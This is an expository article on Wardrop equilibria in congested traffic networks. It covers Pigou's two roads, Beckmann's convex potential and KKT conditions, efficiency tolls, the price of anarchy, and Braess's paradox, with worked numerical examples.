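# Wardrop equilibria in selfish routing: existence, uniqueness and first-order conditions

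## The routing model and Wardrop's condition

A Wardrop equilibrium is a division of traffic among the routes of a congested network in which no traveller can save time by switching. For any given trip, all the routes in use take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. Transport planners use the idea to forecast how drivers will respond to a new bridge, an extra lane or a toll, and telecommunications researchers apply it to data crossing a network. The subject is called selfish routing because each traveller minimises their own journey time without central coordination.

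### Links, routes and flows

A network consists of nodes and links. In a road network the nodes are intersections and each link is a one-way stretch of road, so a two-way street counts as two links. A route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. The graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives other examples of networks, such as airports joined by flights and ports joined by shipping channels.

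Each origin-destination pair has a demand, the amount of traffic that must get from the origin to the destination, usually in vehicles per hour. The basic model takes demand as given. In practice, planners calculate it before modeling route choice, by estimating how many trips people make, where they go, and whether they drive.

Travellers choose routes, but congestion happens on links, so the model has two sets of variables: hᵣ is the flow on route r, and fₐ is the flow on link a. A link's flow is the sum of the flows on all routes that use it, whatever their origins and destinations.

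Suppose three towns, A, B and C, are joined by a road from A to B (link 1), a road from B to C (link 2) and a direct road from A to C (link 3). Each hour 200 drivers go from A to B and 100 go from B to C, and each group has only one route. Another 600 go from A to C, either directly or through B. If 400 of them drive direct and 200 go through B, the hourly flow is 200 + 200 = 400 on link 1, 100 + 200 = 300 on link 2 and 400 on link 3.

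The last part of the model is a travel-time function t(x) for each link, which gives the time to cross the link when its flow is x. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) states the usual assumptions that t is continuous, nonnegative and nondecreasing, and that it depends only on the link's own flow. Planners most often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, t(x) = t₀(1 + 0.15(x/u)⁴), where t₀ is the time on the empty road and u is its capacity. Compared with an empty road, the trip takes 15 per cent longer at capacity and 3.4 times as long at twice the capacity.

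Simpler functions will do for the three towns. With flows in hundreds of vehicles per hour and times in minutes:

| Link | Flow | Travel-time function | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A to B) | 4 | 2 + x | 6 |
| 2 (B to C) | 3 | 3 + 2x | 9 |
| 3 (A to C) | 4 | 7 + 2x | 15 |

The time on a route, Tᵣ, is the sum of the times on its links. The trip from A to C through B therefore takes 6 + 9 = 15 minutes, the same as the direct road.

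### Wardrop's first principle

*Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (Wardrop, 1952) deals mostly with vehicle speeds and traffic signals, but gives about five pages to the choice between alternative routes. There John Glen Wardrop, an English mathematician who worked on traffic for the British government, proposed two criteria for how traffic might divide. His first principle describes what drivers would do if left alone. Every route in use then has the same journey time, and a lone vehicle trying any of the unused routes would need longer. The second criterion is that the average journey time is as small as possible, and this division is now called the system optimum.

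As a formula, the condition reads:

if hᵣ > 0, then Tᵣ ≤ Tₛ for every route s that serves the same trip.

When routes r and s both carry traffic, the inequality holds in both directions and the two times are equal. When s is empty, its time can be anything from Tᵣ upwards. (Wardrop wrote "less than", which strictly read would rule out an empty route that ties with the used ones. The modern definition allows the tie.)

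The 400/200 split between the three towns satisfies the condition. An even split of 300 and 300 does not, because the trip through B then takes 18 minutes and the direct road takes 13, so drivers going through B have a reason to switch. If engineers improve the direct road so that its travel-time function becomes 2 + x, all 600 drivers take it and need 8 minutes. The route through B would take 9 minutes with only its local traffic, so no through traffic uses it. The condition still holds, because the inequality requires only that no alternative be faster than a route in use, not that the two travel times be equal.

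Wardrop solved the problem for routes that share no links. He gave route i the travel time bᵢ/(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), where qᵢ is its flow, bᵢ its time at zero flow and pᵢ the flow at which the time would become infinite. If the routes in use have a common journey time t, they are the routes with bᵢ < t, and each carries qᵢ = pᵢ(1 − bᵢ/t). The equilibrium time is the t at which these flows add up to the actual demand. For real networks, where routes overlap, Wardrop called the problem "very complicated" and only suggested that the same two criteria should apply.

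### Why travellers must be infinitely small

Game theory studies situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its central notion is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only their own. Wardrop describes his first criterion in almost the same way, with traffic settling down until "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route".

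A Nash equilibrium can violate Wardrop's condition when players are large. Suppose the 600 drivers from A to C form two convoys of 300, each of which must stay together, and one convoy takes each route. The convoy going through B needs 18 minutes and the convoy on the direct road needs 13. The slower convoy has no reason to switch, because its own 300 vehicles would raise the time on the direct road to 19 minutes. The faster convoy has no reason to switch either. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium between two players, but it violates Wardrop's condition because the travel times on the two routes differ by five minutes.

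The discrepancy shrinks as each player controls less traffic. One extra vehicle per hour on the route through B lengthens the trip by about two seconds, so a single driver would ignore only a saving smaller than that. Wardrop's condition is exact when one traveller has no effect on travel times, so the model treats traffic as a continuum of infinitesimal travellers, each of whom can compare the current times on all routes knowing that switching will not change them. Haurie and Marcotte, whose result Correa and Stier-Moses report, proved that the Nash equilibrium of a network game with finitely many players approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows. Boyles and colleagues compare the continuum to how engineers treat a steel beam as continuous material, though it consists of atoms.

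The assumption has been explicit since the 1950s. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) assume that each road user decides as though their own choice did not affect traffic conditions. They treat large trucking firms near their terminals, and the armed forces, as exceptions that need a modified model. In their equilibrium, the flow on a road produces a speed that attracts exactly that flow. For example, suppose 600 vehicles an hour produce a speed of 30 miles per hour. If that speed attracts 700 vehicles, traffic will slow down, and if it attracts 500, traffic will speed up, so the road is in equilibrium only if it attracts 600.

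### Early history

The idea predates its mathematical formulation by more than a century. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, trace it to the German geographer Johann Georg Kohl, who wrote in 1841 about travellers choosing routes in a congested network. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou considered two roads between the same two points and argued that traffic, left to itself, would spread until driving a cart was equally troublesome on both.

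Pigou's two roads were meant to illustrate a claim that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much, as McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. Frank Knight, an American economist, criticized the example in 1924. He replaced the carts with trucks and made one road broad but badly surfaced and the other good but narrow. Trucks crowd onto the narrow road until congestion makes the broad one equally profitable, which is Wardrop's condition for two routes. Knight was disputing Pigou's general claim about industries, and Pigou dropped the roads from later editions of the book. Transport economists revived them in the 1950s.

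In a 1952 paper, Wardrop stated the condition in the form that traffic engineers still quote. A few years later, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper pointed out that traffic equilibrium is related to Nash equilibrium.

### What the model leaves out

The model is static. Demand and flow are constant rates, and every vehicle on a link takes the same time to cross it. *Network Models of Route Choice*, a 2016 article by the transport researcher Benjamin Heydecker for the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, describes the model as intended for intervals short enough for flows to be roughly constant but long enough for passing fluctuations not to matter. A morning rush hour fits that description loosely at best, because delays grow as the road fills and the quickest route may change.

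Boyles and colleagues add less obvious objections. A driver is slowed by the vehicles ahead and hardly at all by those behind, but a travel-time function makes each extra vehicle delay everyone on the link. Real flow cannot exceed a road's capacity, but the Bureau of Public Roads formula puts no upper limit on x, so x is closer to the number of vehicles wanting to use the road than to the number passing a point. Queues also spill back, so when a road narrows, the delay occurs before the bottleneck, but the formula assigns it to the narrow link itself. Dynamic models, which follow traffic through time, fix much of this. However, they need more data and computing, and their theory is less clean because a dynamic equilibrium need not exist or be unique.

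Heydecker's IMA article notes that Wardrop's principle assumes travellers care only about journey time and know in advance exactly how long every route will take. The first assumption is easy to relax by combining time, tolls and fuel into a single measure of cost. The second is stronger, and is most plausible for commuters who have driven the same roads for months and least plausible on the day of an accident.

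### Convexity and first-order conditions

Much of what follows uses a few facts about minimising a function. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The feasible flows, which meet every demand with no negative route flows, form a convex set. Between the three towns, for example, splits of 400/200 and 600/0 are both feasible, and so is their average, 500/100. The set of choices for a single truck that must take one road or the other is not convex, because it contains two points and nothing between them.

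A function F is convex if the line segment joining any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, F(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y) for all x and y and every λ between 0 and 1. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. If the graph contains no straight segments, the function is strictly convex and has at most one minimum point.

Now minimise F(x) over x ≥ 0, which is the natural constraint when x is a flow. There are two possibilities. If the minimum lies at some positive x, the slope there must be zero, since otherwise a small step one way or the other would go downhill. F(x) = (x − 3)² has its minimum at x = 3 for this reason. If the minimum lies at x = 0, only steps to the right are possible, so the slope need only be non-negative. F(x) = (x + 2)² has slope 4 at zero, and zero is the best the constraint allows. Three short statements cover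 both cases:

x ≥ 0, F′(x) ≥ 0, and x · F′(x) = 0.

The last condition forces the slope to be zero whenever x is positive. These are the first-order conditions, called KKT conditions after William Karush, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker when the problem has several variables and constraints. For a convex function they are sufficient as well as necessary, because its graph lies on or above each of its tangent lines. Without convexity, a point can satisfy them without minimizing the function. For example, F(x) = 3x − x² has slope 3 at zero, so zero satisfies the conditions, but F(5) = −10 is lower than F(0) = 0.

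In routing, the flows must also add up to a fixed total. Let F be a function of the flows hᵣ on several routes that share one demand, and let Sᵣ be the slope of F as hᵣ increases. Moving a small amount ε from route r to route s changes F by about ε(Sₛ − Sᵣ). At a minimum no such move can lower F, so if hᵣ > 0, then Sᵣ ≤ Sₛ for every other route s. Wardrop used this argument for his second criterion, which minimizes the average time. Under this criterion, a route stays empty if the first vehicles on it would add at least as much to the total time as extra vehicles add on the routes in use.

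If travel times replace the slopes, the inequality becomes Wardrop's first principle. The compact form carries over too. If m is the shortest time available for a trip, equilibrium means hᵣ ≥ 0, Tᵣ − m ≥ 0 and hᵣ(Tᵣ − m) = 0 on each of its routes. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten found a function whose slopes are the travel times, so that, as *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs* (2026) puts it in current terms, Wardrop's conditions are exactly the KKT conditions of a convex problem. According to Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, their work was evidently the first in which economists used the conditions Kuhn and Tucker had just derived to formulate a new problem in economics.

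### Existence, uniqueness and optimisation

A game does not always have an equilibrium. Boyles and colleagues give the example of two players who each show one side of a penny. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever they show, one of them wants to change. Allowing the players to randomise restores an equilibrium, but a planner wants a forecast of traffic, and a traffic model that behaved like this game would not provide one.

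An equilibrium need not be unique. The same book describes a couple who have just separated, in a town with two bars, each wanting to go where the other is not. This game has two equilibria, and nothing in it selects one. In a network, some quantities can be unique while others are not. Suppose two parallel roads run from A to B, followed by two parallel roads from B to C, with 50 vehicles an hour on each of the four. The vehicles on the upper road in the first half may all stay on the upper road in the second, or they may all cross to the lower one. The link flows and travel times are the same in both cases, but the route flows differ. Large planning networks leave much more room for such differences, since Heydecker cites models with over ten thousand links and a billion used routes.

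The last question is whether the equilibrium solves an optimisation problem. If it does and the problem is convex, an equilibrium exists because a continuous function attains its minimum on the closed and bounded set of feasible flows. If the objective is also strictly convex in the link flows, those flows are unique. A computer can also find the equilibrium with a descent method. If the equilibrium does not solve an optimisation problem, it may still exist, but proving this takes other tools.

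## Two parallel roads: equilibrium as the minimum of a function

Pigou gave no figures for his two roads in 1920, but modern accounts usually supply simple ones. Road A is short but narrow and takes x hours when its flow is x. Road B is longer but wide and always takes 1 hour. Total demand is 1, so the flow on B is 1 − x. If a flow of 1 means a thousand vehicles an hour, A takes half an hour when 500 vehicles an hour use it.

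### Equilibrium from Wardrop's condition

If some drivers take B, then x is below 1, A takes less than an hour, and everyone on B could save time by switching. The only possible equilibrium is therefore x = 1, with all the drivers on A. A then takes an hour, the same as the empty road B, so nobody has a reason to switch. Wardrop's own wording, read strictly, does not allow such a tie, so under that reading Pigou's roads would have no equilibrium.

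If we now improve B so that it always takes half an hour, the only equilibrium is x = 1/2, where both roads carry traffic and everyone needs half an hour. Drivers leave B when x is below 1/2, because A is then quicker, and leave A when x is above 1/2, because B is then quicker.

Suppose engineers widen A so that it takes 3x/4 hours. Drivers switch from B until A again takes half an hour, which happens at x = 2/3, so nobody saves any time. Economists call this the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, partly after Anthony Downs, who argued in 1962 that expanding a busy expressway leaves it as congested as before. As McDonald explains, the result holds only if some drivers remain on B and B's travel time does not depend on its traffic. If B also sped up as drivers left it, the wider road would save time for everyone.

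### The area under the curves

Write a(x) for the time on A when its flow is x, and b(y) for the time on B when its flow is y. The Beckmann potential for the two roads is the area under A's curve from zero to x, plus the area under B's curve from zero to 1 − x:

Φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ a(z) dz + ∫₀¹⁻ˣ b(z) dz.

For Pigou's roads this is x²/2 + (1 − x).

To find the slope of Φ, move a small flow ε from B to A. The area under A's curve gains a strip of width ε and height a(x). The area under B's curve loses a strip of width ε and height b(1 − x). So Φ changes by about ε times the difference between the heights, and

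Φ′(x) = a(x) − b(1 − x).

The slope is A's time minus B's time, which is the comparison a driver makes. Because x must lie between 0 and 1, the first-order conditions for a minimum depend on where it falls:

- If 0 < x < 1, the slope must be zero. Both roads are in use and take equally long.
- If x = 0, the slope must be zero or positive. Everyone is on B, and A would be no quicker.
- If x = 1, x can only decrease, so the slope must be zero or negative. Everyone is on A, and B would be no quicker.

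In each case, this is Wardrop's condition. With Pigou's figures, the slope of Φ is x − 1, so Φ falls until x = 1, where its slope is zero and the two roads take equally long. If B took an hour and a half, the slope at x = 1 would be −1/2, and B would still be empty but slower than A. If B took half an hour, the slope would be x − 1/2 and the minimum would be at x = 1/2.

Φ is convex provided that neither road gets quicker as its traffic grows. As x rises, A's time cannot fall and B's time cannot rise, so the slope of Φ never decreases. Every equilibrium is therefore a minimum of Φ, and every minimum is an equilibrium. Φ is continuous, so it has a minimum, and if at least one road's time strictly rises with its flow, the slope strictly rises too and there is only one. (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's convex program extends the argument to any network, with one area for each link.)

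We can see the same result without calculus by drawing a box of width 1. We plot A's time from the left edge rightwards and B's time from the right edge leftwards, since B carries the flow that A does not. A vertical cut at x divides the box in two, and Φ is the area under A's curve to the left of the cut plus the area under B's curve to the right. From left to right, A's curve rises and B's falls or stays level. The total area is smallest when each vertical strip is counted under the lower curve, so the cut that minimises Φ is where the curves cross and the two times are equal.

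Φ also helps to find the equilibrium. Beckmann and McGuire suggested a procedure for use on paper: send all traffic by the quickest routes at current speeds, work out the new speeds, and repeat until nothing changes. They expected the procedure to end if the change to the network was not too big. On the roads with times x and 1/2, it never ends unless it starts at the equilibrium. If x starts a little below 1/2, the procedure sends everyone to A, then everyone to B, then everyone back to A. Moving only part of the traffic, and stopping where Φ is lowest, solves this problem. Starting with everyone on A, this reaches x = 1/2 in one step.

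### What the potential leaves out

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, compared the traffic problem with mechanics, where equilibrium positions also solve problems of this kind. They remarked that this fact had prompted "some speculation about nature's grand design" (quoted in Boyce et al.). A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl, where its potential energy is least. Drivers similarly reach the minimum of Φ by comparing two travel times, without knowing anything about Φ.

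Φ falls anyway, because a small group that moves to a quicker road lowers it by the time that the group saves. The formula omits what the move does to other people. The drivers already on the road that the group joins are delayed, and those on the road it leaves may speed up, but neither effect enters Φ. Total travel time includes both. It is each road's flow multiplied by its time:

C(x) = x·a(x) + (1 − x)·b(1 − x),

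which for Pigou's roads is x² + (1 − x). The two functions behave quite differently:

| Flow on A | Time on A | Time on B | Φ | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Φ is lowest at the equilibrium, x = 1, whereas total time is lowest at the system optimum, x = 1/2, where it is 3/4. With a thousand vehicles an hour, each hour's traffic spends 750 vehicle-hours on the road at the optimum and 1,000 at equilibrium. Total time at equilibrium is the same as if everyone used B, so closing A would not make the drivers' trips any longer.

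No driver is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium. The 500 drivers an hour on A take half an hour instead of an hour, and the 500 on B still take an hour. But the optimum does not last without intervention, because any driver on B could save almost half an hour by switching to A.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses write that an equilibrium of this kind "does not optimize any global criterion per se". This is consistent with the equilibrium minimising Φ, because Φ is not a criterion that a planner would have reason to adopt. Φ is the total time drivers would need if they entered the roads one after another and each was unaffected by those who entered later. Total travel time instead counts every driver's time at the final level of congestion. The two measures agree when travel times do not depend on flow.

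### Marginal travel time

The system optimum obeys a rule of the same form as Wardrop's condition. Differentiating C gives

C′(x) = [a(x) + x·a′(x)] − [b(1 − x) + (1 − x)·b′(1 − x)].

Each bracket is the marginal travel time of a road, t(x) + x·t′(x). The term t(x) is an additional driver's own travel time. The term x·t′(x) is the total delay this driver causes the x others on the road, each of whom takes t′(x) longer.

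At equilibrium, one more vehicle an hour on road A lengthens the trip by a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds. Across the thousand vehicles on that road, the delay adds up to an hour. The additional driver therefore adds two hours to the total travel time, one for their own trip and one in delays to the others, whereas on road B they would have added only one.

The first-order conditions have the same form as before, with marginal times in place of travel times. At the system optimum, the roads in use have equal marginal times, and an empty road has a marginal time at least as large. For Pigou's roads the marginal times are 2x and 1, which are equal at x = 1/2. The conditions are sufficient for an optimum if marginal times never fall as flow rises, as is the case when the travel-time functions are nondecreasing and convex.

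Pigou made this argument with carts. He wrote that moving a few of them off the crowded road could greatly reduce the trouble for those that stayed, while adding only slightly to the trouble on the other road. In the numerical version, if a tenth of the drivers move from A to B, those who move still need an hour each, and the other nine tenths save six minutes each.

### Tolls

The optimum is an equilibrium in marginal times, so a planner can produce it by charging a toll of x·t′(x) on each road, which makes drivers face those times. On A the toll is x, so time plus toll is 2x, and drivers divide equally between the roads. A fixed toll of 1/2 on A, the value of x·t′(x) at the optimum, has the same effect, because x + 1/2 equals 1 when x = 1/2. These tolls are in hours, so if drivers value an hour at £20, the fixed toll is £10. Beckmann and colleagues proposed such charges for whole networks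 and called them efficiency tolls.

The toll by itself does not make drivers better off. Those on A now spend half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half hour, and those on B spend an hour, so everyone's time plus toll is 1, the same as before. Half the drivers pay 1/2 each, so the revenue is 1/4, which equals the saving in total time. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll, and drivers share in it only if the money is returned to them in some form.

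Knight argued that a private owner of the crowded road would set the right toll without any help from the government. On Pigou's roads he was correct. An owner who charges p attracts drivers until x + p = 1, so the revenue is x(1 − x), which is greatest at x = 1/2 with a toll of 1/2. But the argument needs B to be immune to congestion. Suppose instead that B takes 1/2 + y hours when its flow is y:

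| | Flow on A | Time on A | Time on B | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| System optimum | 5/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 0.72 |
| A's owner maximises revenue | 3/8 | 3/8 | 9/8 | 0.84 |

The owner of A now charges 3/4, because every driver the toll pushes onto B makes B slower and A more attractive. Total time is higher than with no toll. The efficient tolls are 5/8 on A and 3/8 on B. With a fixed number of drivers, only the difference between the tolls matters, so a toll of 1/4 on A alone would also produce the optimum. If people could choose not to travel, the level of the tolls would matter too, and both roads would need a toll.

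Pigou's example reached transport policy slowly. According to McDonald, the economist Alan Walters was apparently the first to use it in a discussion of charging for congested roads, in 1954. An ideal toll would vary by road and by hour, so Walters suggested a cruder scheme, a special licence for driving in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. London introduced a similar congestion charge in 2003.

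Just as the equilibrium under marginal times is the optimum for the original times, the optimum under average times is the equilibrium for the original times. The average time is the mean of t between zero and x, which is the area under the curve divided by x. Total time computed with these averages is Φ. On Pigou's road A the average is x/2, so a planner who mistakenly believed that A took x/2 hours and tried to minimise total time would send everyone there, just as selfish drivers do.

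Whole vehicles and fleets, unlike infinitesimal drivers, can settle on other flows on the same two roads.

### How much time selfish routing wastes

The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the least possible total travel time. For Pigou's roads it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in any network where the travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic, with nonnegative slope and intercept.

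Pigou's roads reach that limit only when demand is exactly 1. If demand is 1/2 or less, the equilibrium is optimal because both the equilibrium and the optimum put everyone on A. If demand is 2, half the drivers take each road at equilibrium and the ratio is 8/7. At a demand of 10 the ratio is about 1.03, because nearly everyone takes B at both the equilibrium and the optimum. Cominetti (2020), in *Non-Atomic Routing Games*, describes a similar pattern in traffic studies, where the ratio is usually close to 1 in light or heavy traffic and fluctuates in between.

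Steeper curves can make the ratio larger. Correa and Stier-Moses replace A's time by xⁿ and leave B's at 1. Everyone still takes A at equilibrium and needs an hour. If n is large, however, moving a small fraction of the drivers to B makes A almost instantaneous, so the ratio grows without limit as n rises. For n = 4, the power in the Bureau of Public Roads formula, about 67 per cent of drivers take A at the optimum and need 12 minutes, and the ratio is 2.15. The bound Cominetti gives for polynomials of degree four implies that no network with Bureau of Public Roads travel times can have a higher ratio.

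## Braess's network: existence and uniqueness from Beckmann's convex program

On Pigou's two parallel roads, each route is a single road. In networks where routes share links, opening a new road can make every driver's trip longer at equilibrium, which cannot happen on parallel roads. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published a four-node example in 1968. Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated his paper into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*.

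All drivers travel from A to D, through B, C or both, and the total demand is 6. At flow x, the travel time is 10x on links A–B and C–D, and 50 + x on links A–C and B–D. A fifth link runs one way from B to C and takes 10 + x. Braess gave no units, but we can read the flows as thousands of vehicles an hour and the times as minutes.

While the middle link is closed, half the drivers take each outer route and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. When the link opens, the first driver to go A–B–C–D needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes, so others follow. The middle route uses both narrow streets, so each driver who switches to it adds traffic to a narrow street they previously avoided. If z thousand drivers an hour take the middle route and the rest divide equally between the outer routes, the middle route takes 70 + 11z minutes and each outer route takes 83 + 4.5z. The times are equal at z =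 2, when all three routes take 92 minutes.

At that point no driver gains by going back to an outer route, but closing the link would shorten everyone's trip. Total time is 498 + 14z + 6.5z² thousand vehicle-minutes, which is lowest at z = 0, so the system optimum leaves the new link empty. In *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a note on his website, Braess calls the result counterintuitive but not a real paradox, because it comes from the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

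### The program

Write Φₐ(f) = ∫₀ᶠ tₐ(x) dx for the area under link a's travel-time function up to flow f. Beckmann's program, for any network and any number of demands, is to minimise

Φ = Σₐ Φₐ(fₐ)

over the feasible flows. These are the flows in which the routes serving demand k carry dₖ in total, no route flow is negative, and each link's flow is the sum of the flows on the routes through it.

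In Braess's network, the narrow streets contribute 5x² each, the highways 50x + x²/2 each, and the middle link 10x + x²/2. With z on the middle route, the narrow streets carry 3 + z/2 and the highways 3 − z/2, so

Φ = 399 − 13z + 3.25z².

The slope of Φ is −13 + 6.5z, the middle route's time minus an outer route's. Φ is lowest at z = 2, where all three routes take the same time.

| | Middle link closed | Middle link open |
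|---|---|---|
| Flow on each outer route | 3 | 2 |
| Flow on the middle route | none | 2 |
| Time on each narrow street | 30 | 40 |
| Time on each highway | 53 | 52 |
| Time on the middle link | none | 12 |
| Trip time | 83 | 92 |
| Total time | 498 | 552 |
| Φ | 399 | 386 |

Opening a link cannot raise the minimum of Φ, because the old flows remain feasible. In Braess's network, opening the link lowers the minimum by 13 but raises total travel time at equilibrium by 54.

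The formula covers only flows that divide the outer traffic equally, but the minimum of Φ over these flows is also its minimum over all flows. Reversing every journey and swapping B with C leaves the network unchanged, so every flow has a mirror image with the same Φ. Since Φ is convex, the average of the two flows has a Φ no higher than theirs, and this average divides the outer traffic equally.

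### Existence

The program has a solution because a continuous function attains its minimum on a non-empty, closed and bounded set. The feasible set is non-empty if every demand has at least one route. It is bounded because each route carries between zero and the demand it serves, and there are finitely many routes if none visits a node twice. It is closed because the limit of a sequence of feasible flows satisfies the same equations and inequalities. Φ is continuous because the area under a curve changes only slightly when its right-hand edge moves slightly.

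To prove the theorem, we take a sequence of feasible flows whose potentials approach the greatest lower bound of Φ. The flows are bounded, so some subsequence converges. Its limit is feasible, and by continuity the limit's potential equals the greatest lower bound. Braess used a sequence of this kind to prove that an optimal flow exists, his term for one that makes the longest trip any driver takes as short as possible.

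If the feasible set is not closed, Beckmann's program may have no minimum. When demand in Braess's network is 20, the middle link is too slow for anyone to use, and the minimum is at z = 0. If every route had to carry some traffic, z would have to be positive, but halving any positive z would lower the objective, so no flow would minimize it.

### First-order conditions

The program's solutions are useful for forecasting traffic only if they are equilibria. Adding a small flow ε to route r adds ε to the flow on every link of the route, so Φ rises by about ε times the sum of the link times. The slope of Φ with respect to hᵣ is therefore the route's travel time, Tᵣ.

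The KKT conditions attach a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint. Let mₖ be the multiplier for the constraint that demand k must travel, and nᵣ the multiplier for the constraint that hᵣ cannot be negative. For each route r that serves demand k, the conditions are

Tᵣ − mₖ − nᵣ = 0, nᵣ ≥ 0, hᵣ ≥ 0 and hᵣ · nᵣ = 0.

The first equation gives nᵣ = Tᵣ − mₖ, where Tᵣ is the route's travel time. Therefore Tᵣ = mₖ if the route carries traffic, and Tᵣ ≥ mₖ if it is empty. Since some route must carry the demand, the multiplier mₖ is the shortest time available for the trip, which is the equilibrium travel time. The first-order conditions are therefore Wardrop's conditions.

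Every minimizer of Φ satisfies these conditions, since otherwise moving a small amount of flow to a faster route would lower Φ. A minimizer exists, so an equilibrium does too.

Conversely, every equilibrium minimises Φ. Let f be an equilibrium and g any other feasible flow. Since a link's time never falls as its flow grows, the area under its curve between fₐ and gₐ satisfies

Φₐ(gₐ) − Φₐ(fₐ) ≥ tₐ(fₐ) · (gₐ − fₐ).

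If gₐ is larger than fₐ, the curve in between lies at or above the height tₐ(fₐ), so the added area is at least the rectangle on the right. If gₐ is smaller, the curve in between lies at or below that height, so the lost area is at most the rectangle. Adding up over the links gives

Φ(g) − Φ(f) ≥ Σₐ tₐ(fₐ)gₐ − Σₐ tₐ(fₐ)fₐ.

Both sums are total travel times with every link's time fixed at its equilibrium value. In the second sum every driver takes a quickest route, so it equals Σₖ mₖdₖ. The first sum is at least as large, because no driver can take less than the quickest time. Hence Φ(g) ≥ Φ(f), so the equilibrium f minimizes Φ over the feasible flows.

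With nondecreasing travel times, the minimisers of Φ are exactly the equilibria. Braess proved that the minimisers are equilibria, using the KKT conditions in much the same form. He also showed that an equilibrium assigns each node a time. In his example, A has time 0, B 40, C 52 and D 92. A link's travel time is never less than the difference between the times at its two ends, and it equals that difference if the link carries traffic. For instance, the highway from A to C takes 52 − 0 = 52 minutes, and the middle link takes 52 − 40 = 12.

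These node times let us test for an equilibrium without listing the routes, which are too numerous in a large network. Suppose the middle link in Braess's network has just opened and everyone is still on the outer routes. The quickest way to C is now through B and takes 40 minutes, but half the traffic is on the highway from A to C, which takes 53 minutes, so the flow is not an equilibrium.

### Unique flows and unique times

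Suppose every link's time strictly increases with its flow, and two equilibria f and g differ on at least one link. The flow halfway between them is feasible. Each area function Φₐ is strictly convex, so on links where f and g differ, its value at the midpoint is less than the average of its values at fₐ and gₐ. On the other links, the value equals the average. Φ would then be lower at the midpoint than at f and g, which both minimise it. This is a contradiction, so the equilibrium link flows are unique.

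Route flows need not be unique, as the earlier example of roads in two stages shows. In Braess's network they are unique because each route contains a link that no other route uses (B–D, A–C or B–C).

If some link times stay constant over a range of flows, link flows may differ between equilibria, but link travel times do not. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) give a short proof of this classical result in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*. Let f and g be two minimisers of Φ. Φ is convex, so it cannot exceed its minimum anywhere on the line segment between them, and is therefore constant there. Φ is also a sum of convex functions Φₐ, one for each link, and none of them rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. If one fell below that line, Φ would fall below its minimum. Each Φₐ is therefore a straight line between fₐ and gₐ. Its slope is the link's travel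 time tₐ, so tₐ is constant between the two flows and tₐ(fₐ) = tₐ(gₐ).

Link times are unique, so route times and trip times are too. Total travel time equals Σₖ mₖdₖ, so it is also unique. The price of anarchy therefore does not depend on which equilibrium the drivers reach.

The same proof shows that a link's equilibrium flow is unique if its travel time strictly increases with flow, even if the times on other links do not. Braess's stronger claim, that the whole equilibrium is unique if every route contains at least one such link, is false. If a road whose travel time rises with flow leads to two parallel roads with the same constant travel time, every route contains the first road, but drivers can divide between the other two in any proportion.

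### Why the shortcut slows everyone down

Let V(d) be the minimum of Φ when there is a single demand d, and let m be the equilibrium trip time. Then V′(d) = m, so an extra unit of demand raises the minimum by about m.

To see this, suppose ε extra drivers join a quickest route and the others stay where they are. Φ rises by about εm. The new minimum is no higher than this, so V(d + ε) is at most V(d) + εm, apart from an error that shrinks faster than ε. It is also at least V(d) + εm, because the frozen-time inequality in the previous proof still holds when g serves a different demand. Removing ε drivers from a used route gives matching bounds for V(d − ε). Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove the result with convex duality and note that it is less well known than the program's other properties. V is also convex, so the equilibrium travel time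 m never falls when demand rises.

In Braess's network we can work out the trip time for every demand:

| Demand d | Flow on the middle route | Trip time, link open | Trip time, link closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.64 | d | 10 + 21d | 50 + 5.5d |
| 3.64 to 8.89 | (80 − 9d)/13 | (1010 + 31d)/13 | 50 + 5.5d |
| Above 8.89 | 0 | 50 + 5.5d | 50 + 5.5d |

At a demand of 2, everyone takes the middle route and the trip takes 52 minutes, compared with 61 without the middle link. The link lengthens the trip when demand is between about 2.58 and 8.89. Above 8.89, the narrow streets are so congested that nobody uses it. From 3.64 to 8.89, the flow on the link falls as demand grows. Braess noticed this and warned against a method that assigns traffic in equal slices, each to the routes that are quickest at that moment. At a demand of 20, the first slices take the middle route and stay there, although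 no one uses it at equilibrium.

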